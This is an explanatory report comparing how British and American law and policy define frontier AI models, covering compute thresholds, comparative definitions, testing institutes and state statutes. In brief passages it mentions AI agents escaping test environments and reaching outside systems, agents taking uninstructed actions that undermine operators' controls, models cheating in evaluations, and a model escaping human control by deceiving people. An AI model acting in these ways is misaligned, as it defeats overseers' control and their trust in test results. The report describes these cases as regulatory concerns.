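# How the United Kingdom and the United States define frontier AI models and describe their risks

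## What a definition of a frontier model has to settle

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train them. The governments of the United Kingdom and the United States both test these models for dangerous abilities, and have had a written agreement since 2024 to work together on the testing. But they share no legal definition of a frontier model, so a model can qualify in one country and not in the other. A definition determines which developers must give a government reports, test results or access.

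### Models, systems and developers

A model is the very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. During training, a computer adjusts the weights using text, images and other data until the model gives useful output. A system combines the model with the things a user needs to interact with it, such as instructions, filters, a chat window and perhaps tools for browsing the web or running code. An agent is a system that uses such tools to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and it need not be the one that sells the system. For example, a bank can build a customer-service assistant on a model that it rents from another organisation.

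Legal texts apply to different points in this chain. US federal law, as quoted in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition covers credit-scoring programs as well as the most capable models, so it does not distinguish frontier models from other AI. Guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 covers agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the guidance's central term, "control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The computer system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Only a running system can have a control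 incident, so the term does not apply to stored weights.

A general-purpose model, which US texts often call a "foundation model", can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats this as the feature that separates frontier AI from conventional tools. This generality makes regulation harder because lawmakers can't start from the product's purpose, as safety law for cars or medical devices can. A model that can both draft letters and look for flaws in software has no single purpose, so lawmakers have looked for something else to measure.

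One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, where 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Before training starts, developers can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data. Training compute is only a stand-in for ability, because better data or methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

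The other option is to define a frontier model by its abilities. Evaluators measure these through capability evaluations, in which they set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a piece of software, and score the results. This comes much closer to what governments worry about, but it requires a model to test, so developers cannot use it to find out before training whether a rule will apply. The score also depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and what tools they gave the model. Even a score that looks sound can be misleading if the model cheated. The US government's testing centre has published research on models that cheat in evaluations of agents, and features it on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

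### The four choices

Anyone defining a frontier model has to decide what the rule applies to, what to measure, where to draw the line, and who sets and updates it.

A definition can apply to the model, a system built on it, or the developer. The choice matters because companies use new models inside their own laboratories before anyone else sees them. The Commons committee listed weak controls on training, testing and internal use among ten gaps in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A rule that applied only to products on sale would leave that gap open, however strict its other terms were.

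Drafters can define a frontier model by compute, a test score, the developer's revenue, or a comparison with other models. The British wording uses a comparison. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, summarises it as covering models that at least match today's most advanced ones. In setting the threshold, drafters have to balance certainty against staying current. Developers can tell exactly where they stand against a fixed number, but it becomes outdated as the technology advances. A comparison with the best existing models stays current, but lawyers could disagree about whether a given model meets it.

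A definition also has to settle who decides which models count. A legislature can write a numerical threshold into law and amend it later, or it can leave the decision to a minister or an agency. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test. If nobody in government has the task, it falls to the developers. The Commons committee found roughly this situation in Britain, where companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee would have ministers set the level of risk that society accepts, government scientists supply the evidence, and a regulator with legal powers enforce the result.

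Three invented models show how much each choice matters. Alder took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, completes 30% of the tasks in a hacking test, and is available to the public through a chatbot. Birch took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, completes 70%, and is also on public sale. Cedar took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, completes 45%, and is used only inside its developer's laboratory. An invented law defines a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it covers Alder and Cedar. Each later row of the table changes one choice in that law.

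| Choice that changes | Rule | Models caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that only the legislature can amend | Alder, Cedar |
| Object | Systems on public sale whose model is above 10²⁶ FLOP | Alder |
| Measure | Models that complete at least half of the hacking test | Birch |
| Line | Models above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Who decides | An agency may revise the figure, and after a year raises it to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Alder |

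Changing the measure is the hardest of these edits to make cleanly, because someone must also choose a pass mark for the test. Changing who decides has no immediate effect, but it matters a year later, when the agency has concluded that a model like Cedar is no longer remarkable and the legislature has not yet considered the question. Birch is a difficult case for anyone who favours compute as the measure, because it is the most dangerous of the three models at hacking but took the least compute to train.

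### Which documents bind a developer

Four kinds of document define frontier AI, but only one kind can by itself require a private company to do anything.

A statute is a law passed by Parliament in Britain, or by Congress or a state legislature in the United States. It can impose duties on a developer and set penalties for breaching them. It can also give an agency the power to write detailed rules with the same force.

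In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and has no penalty. For now the new term means the same as the old one in federal law, so "SI systems" in a US document does not mean machines that outthink people. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence", but only Congress could enact one.

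A president can also easily undo an executive order. President Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on the day he took office in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

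An order can still affect a developer. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company may decline to give the government access under Order 14409 but cannot decline the designation itself. The executive also has other means of compulsion. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the voluntary scheme with the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

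A memorandum of understanding (MoU) records what governments intend to do together and is not normally legally binding. Under the 2024 MoU between the United Kingdom and the United States, the two countries' testing institutes agreed to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to carry out at least one joint test. Developers are not parties to the MoU and have no obligations under it. The institutes have separate agreements with individual companies, which are also voluntary in that a company can refuse to sign.

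A technical standard sets out an agreed method, such as a way to measure something or manage a risk. Companies follow it by choice unless a statute or contract requires it. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents is looser still. It lists ten practices that government agencies recommend, with no duty to adopt any of them.

Voluntary commitments can gain legal weight over time. On the day of the "super intelligence" order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter warn that such commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. This matters because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have done. The effect is slow and hard to predict, and it falls far short of a statutory duty with a set date and a fine.

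### Who does the work

The main British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests frontier models and researches their risks. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the first publicly backed body of its kind. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then led on AI policy. The government renamed it on 14 February 2025. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers directed the institute towards chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and away from bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change.

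The departments around AISI have changed since. By November 2026 the Commons had a committee to scrutinise a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and in October AISI and the Cabinet Office put their names to a set of national defence measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI still has no statutory right to see a model. The Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published at the start of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. Without legislation, a government can do little more than make such requests and offers.

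AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task with no obvious parallel in AISI's published remit. After the order of September 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence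 (CAISSI), with almost exactly the same duties.

CAISI's access to models rests on agreements with individual companies. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the same article, two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think that being closer to the president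 could bring the centre more money and prominence. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST by statute, which would make the centre harder to change by announcement.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, is the US intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects government systems. Because of the NSA's role under Order 14409, the most consequential federal judgement about a model's cyber capability is made in secret, while CAISI's evaluations are unclassified.

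Congress can legislate for the whole country and override state laws, which is called preemption. Until Congress overrides them, state legislatures can bind developers directly. How far Congress should preempt state AI laws is disputed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, and incoming committee leaders were already lobbying over who would control AI policy. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

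As of December 2026, Britain tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. US state laws define these models by training compute, while the US executive branch identifies them using a classified test of cyber capability.

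## The British definition: models that match or exceed today's best

The British government defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. Officials wrote this definition in autumn 2023 for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It does not include a compute figure or a test score. It also doesn't require a model to be dangerous, unlike the definition in a research paper that had made the case for regulating frontier AI a few months earlier.

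### Where the term came from

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety rules for what it called frontier AI models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples included a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and one that escapes human control by deceiving people.

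The word "could" matters in this definition because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone had tested the model. Nobody could reliably predict when a dangerous ability would appear. The paper therefore suggested that regulators look at models that advance the state of the art, and assume that the next generation might be dangerous. It compares models with one another only to guess which ones might be dangerous.

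Some of the authors wanted to define frontier development by the comparison itself, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. Such work could be identified, for instance, by its use of more training compute than went into any model already in use. They argued that if the definition depends on danger, a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model is before it knows whether the rules apply.

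A comparative definition already existed in a paper by Toby Shevlane and others on evaluating models for extreme risks, and Anderljung and colleagues quote it in a footnote. It required a frontier model to be close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models, and to differ from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition would exclude a near-copy of a model that evaluators had already examined.

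Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. They called frontier AI "a dynamic category" and thought a better definition was possible, but did not settle on one.

### The wording at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government published a discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit. Pinsent Masons quotes the government's definition. The countries at the summit adopted a longer version in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, AI companies accepted a third version as part of a set of voluntary commitments. ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces that text.

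| Text | What it covers | Comparison with other models | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | "highly capable foundation models" | None in the definition itself | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| UK government, October 2023 | General-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Not a condition |
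| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | As in October, plus "relevant specific narrow AI" | As in October | A condition only for narrow AI, which "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | General-purpose "models or systems" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Not a condition |

The biggest change came in October 2023, when the definition stopped requiring dangerous abilities. Since then, a model's status as frontier AI has depended on whether it matches or exceeds the leading models, not on whether it is dangerous. The Bletchley signatories expected to find danger at the frontier but did not make it a condition. Their text places "particular safety risks" there and describes misuse and loss of control.

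The Bletchley text also included narrow AI, meaning programs built for one kind of task. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left these out. They thought more targeted laws would deal better with, for example, software that searches for toxic molecules. The declaration covers "relevant" narrow AI but gives no criterion for relevance. Its grammar also leaves unclear whether a narrow program has to match today's most advanced models, and it's hard to see how one would compare a program that designs proteins with a chatbot. The Seoul text omits narrow AI.

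The Seoul text adds systems, which matters because tools can increase a model's capabilities. A company might give a model slightly behind the leaders a web browser and a way to run code, and end up with a system that performs as well as the leading models. But the benchmark for that system is still "the most advanced models", and the text does not specify whether those models get tools too.

A smaller change is that "today's most advanced models" in the Bletchley Declaration became "the most advanced models" in the Seoul wording. Read literally, "today" means November 2023, which would set a fixed level that a great many models had passed by 2026. If "today" means the day someone applies the definition, the level rises whenever a better model appears. The second reading is more natural, and the undated Seoul wording supports it.

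The word "match" causes problems under either reading. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) included models "close to" the leaders, but the British definition has no such margin. Taken strictly, it excludes the world's second-best model. Models also have different strengths. If one company's model is best at hacking and another's is best at biology, a third might equal the leader in one field and fall well short in the other. The definition does not specify whether a model must match all of the leaders' capabilities or only some.

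### What happens when a leading model falls behind

A model can leave the British category without changing, because the definition compares it with today's best models. How soon this happens depends on how fast the best models improve. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, cites AISI tests showing that the length of cyber task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well above that trend.

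An invented model called Elm is the best in the world in January 2026 and can reliably complete two-hour hacking tasks. If the length of task the best models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/5), or about 5.3, over a year. By January 2027 the best models can complete tasks of between ten and eleven hours, while Elm's ability is unchanged.

On a strict reading, Elm stopped being a frontier model on the day a better one came out. Adding a margin would delay this only slightly. If the definition covered every model with at least half the leader's task length, Elm would remain a frontier model for five months, or ten months if the threshold were a quarter. These figures depend on one kind of test and on a trend that may not continue, but a faster trend would shorten both periods.

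It is harder to say whether Elm should stop counting as a frontier model. One argument for removing it is that its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, has fallen. Defenders have had a year to use stronger models to find and repair the software flaws that Elm can exploit. Anderljung and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning, since they expected some models to stop qualifying as society's defences improved.

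But defences don't improve everywhere at the same rate. Many organisations run old software that nobody updates, and defences against biological weapons can't be deployed as quickly as a software patch. The newer models may also have strong safeguards or a restricted list of users, while Elm has become cheap and widely available. In that case a criminal would choose Elm, and the better models he can't use would not protect anyone. People may also make Elm more capable after its release, for example by giving it better tools.

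The problem is worse for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and cannot recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Suppose that Fir, an invented open-weight model, appears in January 2027 and is ten months behind the leaders. On the same trend, it can complete tasks of about two and a half hours. Fir is better than Elm was when Elm led the world, but it has never matched the most advanced models of its day, so under the strict reading it was never a frontier model.

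A lawmaker could partly fix this by providing that a model keeps its frontier status once it qualifies. Elm would then stay in the category, but Fir would still be outside it, as would any new model that matched Elm's abilities two years later but was developed with less care.

Anderljung and colleagues describe a different reference point that deals with both models. It is the most capable model that evaluators have shown to lack dangerous abilities, rather than the most capable model in existence. The rules then apply to every model that is likely to outperform it, and the category changes only when someone has evidence about danger. If evaluators have cleared a model that completes one-hour tasks, the rules cover both Elm and Fir, however far ahead the leaders are. If evaluators later clear one that completes three-hour tasks, perhaps because defences have improved, the rules no longer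 cover either.

This version has its own problems, according to the paper. It is hard to know before training whether a model will beat the cleared one, because a new algorithm or better data can make a model better even with less compute, and the details that would reveal this are commercially sensitive. Someone also has to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, which is harder than showing that it has one.

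### Why the wording suits a declaration better than a statute

Anderljung and colleagues cite criteria that a legal definition should meet, which include covering neither too much nor too little, being precise, being understandable to non-experts, being easy to apply and accommodating technical progress. The British wording is easy to understand and accommodates technical progress well. It does badly on the other criteria, but most of those failings matter only when someone has to enforce the definition.

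Because nobody has to enforce a declaration, the governments at Bletchley, including those of the United States and China, could agree that the most advanced models deserved attention without first agreeing on a numerical threshold. The UK government's account of the summit modestly describes the result as an "initial mutual understanding of frontier AI". Before the Seoul summit, CFG, a think tank, objected that the signatories had not agreed on criteria for distinguishing high-risk systems from others, and proposed a fixed compute threshold. The objection is accurate, but a dispute over the threshold could easily have led some governments not to sign.

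Voluntary testing doesn't need a precise definition either, because AISI and a company only have to agree on which model to test. Similarly, under the Seoul Commitments, each company judges which of its own models are frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports 16 companies at the start, and by February 2025 the British government had added more to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

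A more exact definition would not have solved the early problems with voluntary testing, because the institute had no power to demand a model of any kind. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four large developers had agreed to let the government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The Commons science committee found the same problem and, as Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI*, asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

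This definition would be harder to apply in a statute with penalties. Suppose Parliament fined any developer that released a frontier model without first giving a regulator the model's safety test results. To impose a fine, the regulator would have to prove that the model matched the most advanced ones, which would mean choosing the rival models, the tests, the date of the comparison and how close counts as a match. The developer could respond with another test on which its model did worse. Courts do interpret vague terms, but a company facing a fine would have reason to dispute each of these choices.

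Rules that apply during training are even harder to base on a comparison. A developer can't test its own model in advance, and it knows even less about what its rivals are training in private. Its duties could also change because of another company's actions. If a rival released a stronger model the day before a developer's planned release, the developer might no longer have to report anything, which would give some companies a reason to wait.

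There is still a good case for some flexibility, because a fixed number in a statute goes out of date. Parliament often takes more than a year to pass or amend a statute, and in a year the length of the tasks that leading models can complete in AISI's cyber tests would grow about fivefold. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues for starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards detailed rules as regulators learn more. The Commons business committee, which wants a statute, also thinks regulation will have to become more flexible to keep up.

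Parliament could write a general definition and let a regulator decide which models meet it. A developer would know that its model was covered once it received a notice. Anderljung and colleagues consider a version of this in which an expert regulator keeps a list of dangerous capabilities and revises it over time. They worry that the list would only grow, and suggest that the legislature limit its growth by naming the factors the regulator must consider.

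The Commons committee's proposals seem to take a similar approach. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants to place duties on the developers of "designated high-risk systems" and require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially. An open-weight model that lags behind today's best could come under such a scheme if it were dangerous enough. The difficult part would be deciding what makes a system high-risk, and the committee lists the lack of agreed harms and risk thresholds among the gaps ministers still have to fill.

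### Britain's attempts to legislate

Britain's Conservative government initially saw no need for a new AI law. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. A medicines regulator would oversee AI in medicine, for instance, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banking. This left general-purpose models without an obvious regulator, because they belong to no single sector.

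The government acknowledged this in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. It defined "highly capable general-purpose AI" by the same comparison with today's most advanced models. It also created a separate category for highly capable narrow AI, which avoided the confusion in the Bletchley text. Ministers expected that binding duties on developers of the most capable models would eventually be necessary, but they wanted to understand the risks better first. In May 2024 the Commons science committee still judged the sector-by-sector approach to be right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

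Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in cautious terms. "Most powerful" is another comparison, and ministers did not say how they would measure power. No such bill had appeared by December 2025. That month, a minister told MPs that the government wanted its approach to AI laws to balance growth with safety and to "remain adaptable", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025).

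Pressure for a law grew during 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and gained access to outside computer systems. Narayan reported these incidents to Parliament on 7 September. In his statement he used the term "frontier AI" repeatedly without defining it, and he announced no bill on the subject. He offered funding for AI biosecurity and incident response, and said the government would consider strengthening existing cyber-security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

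At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan gave further reasons for not legislating. He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier large language model in Britain, and that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

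The lawyers Breese cites do not support the copyright claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that the minister was overstating the position. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies other material without permission mainly risks a civil claim from the owners. Copyright law also treats small and large models alike, so it does not define frontier AI. Its territorial reach is limited too. Getty Images dropped its claim about training against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Most leading developers are based abroad, so a barrier to training in Britain would have little effect on the models that people in Britain use.

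On 12 October, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not rely on law alone. He did not announce a frontier AI bill. The same day, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes instead to develop good practice with the companies, and some of that practice might later become formal technical standards.

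The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took a similar line before senior MPs on 30 November. He proposed four international guardrails, including human control over AI and independent checks on developers. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Burnham wants other governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit's dates as 27–28 November 2027. If the compact refers to frontier models, it will need a definition that many governments can accept, which may favour another loose comparison.

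The only bill named in 10 Downing Street's account of Burnham's appearance is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health and energy, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties depend on the service an organisation provides, so a hospital's IT supplier could come under the bill even if it uses no AI. Training a frontier model does not by itself bring a company under the bill.

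As of early December 2026, no Act of Parliament defines frontier AI, and the government has not introduced a bill that would. Individual MPs and peers can propose bills, but these rarely pass without government support. The Commons business committee wants its proposed AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so its response to the proposal is due by mid-January 2027.

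## The American statutes: training compute and developer size

California and New York define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same figure. All three texts use the developer's size to decide who has the heavier duties. A developer can estimate its training compute and its size before it has a finished model to test, but it can't apply the British definition that early, because that definition compares the model with today's most advanced ones.

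### How to estimate training compute

Developers and outside analysts usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses to process any one piece of text. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word.

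The 6 comes from the two stages of training. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and predicts the next one. Each of the N active parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this stage takes about 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each weight should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

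N covers only the active parameters because many large models send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure about 18 times as high.

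Suppose a company trains Hazel, an invented model with 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) active parameters, on 3 × 10¹³ (30 trillion) tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Hazel's training so far has used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The company then trains Hazel on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If this later training takes another 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as before, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶. Hazel is then a frontier model in the United States only if the later training counts.

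Hazel exceeds the threshold by 8%, which may well be within the formula's error. The formula leaves out some of the work of processing long documents, for example. A company this close to the threshold would do better to start from its hardware records. If it used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed on average, together they would have performed 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, the first 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations would have taken about 104 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a data centre holds and how long a training run lasted can use the same calculation to check a developer's claims.

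### How a provisional figure became law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, introduced the training compute figure of 10²⁶ operations to American policy. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what it could do, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers of these models had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results to the Commerce Department.

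Until the department wrote better technical conditions, the order used a compute threshold to determine which companies had to report. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

When Biden signed the order, the threshold was well above the compute used to train any known model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The threshold was five times that amount, so in effect it applied to the next generation of models.

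California's legislature adopted the figure in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to disclose information and report incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the compute threshold but drops the cost test. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

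New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the legislature then replaced most of the text. The Senate received the replacement in January 2026 as bill S. 8828, which defines a frontier model in almost exactly California's words (New York State Senate, 2026). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

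Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute. A Utah bill also used the 10²⁶ threshold, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

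Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill uses the California law's threshold and its three-part description of a foundation model: a broad data set, general output and a wide range of tasks. The threshold began as an interim figure in an order that has since been revoked. It is now the standard American definition, although models have changed a great deal since 2023.

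### What counts towards the total

All three American texts include compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so Hazel exceeds the threshold under each of them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. None of the texts mentions distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs, or synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated.

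The EU counts more activities toward training compute. A recital to the AI Act, a passage that explains the law's purpose, includes compute for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to calculate the total.

| Activity | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
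| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The compute used to generate the existing model's outputs should count as synthetic data |
| Other later changes | "Material modifications" count | "Substantial modification" counts | Work meant to improve the model before deployment counts |

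Counting the missing items could put some models over a threshold. Suppose a company trains Juniper, a small invented model with 5 × 10¹⁰ active parameters, on 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. But Hazel generated a fifth of those tokens, 5 × 10¹². Generating text needs only the forward pass, so this took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company counts that, Juniper's total is 1.15 × 10²⁵ and the EU presumes systemic risk. Both totals are far below the American threshold, even though Juniper may have learned much of what Hazel can do.

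FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that the original act defined a frontier model as one that either met the compute threshold or was distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The replacement text dropped the distillation provision, which made the New York law consistent with California's but removed the only American provision written for less expensive models distilled from frontier models.

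Computing used in reinforcement learning is harder to count, because a model may generate many attempts at a problem and then be trained on only the best few. Suppose that 3 × 10²⁵ of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Hazel's later training went on generating attempts. No court has considered whether those operations are part of "computing for" reinforcement learning. The natural reading is that they are, which puts Hazel over the American threshold. A developer could argue that generating the attempts only produced data, and that only the remaining 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP changed any weights. Hazel's total would then be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold.

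The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has its own drafting problem. To determine whether a model is a frontier model, it counts the compute used for any "substantial modification", but it defines such a modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights takes no training compute, and the definition is circular because it assumes the model is already a frontier model. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce write criteria for substantial modifications, which could fix some of this. Compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts regardless, because the bill names them separately.

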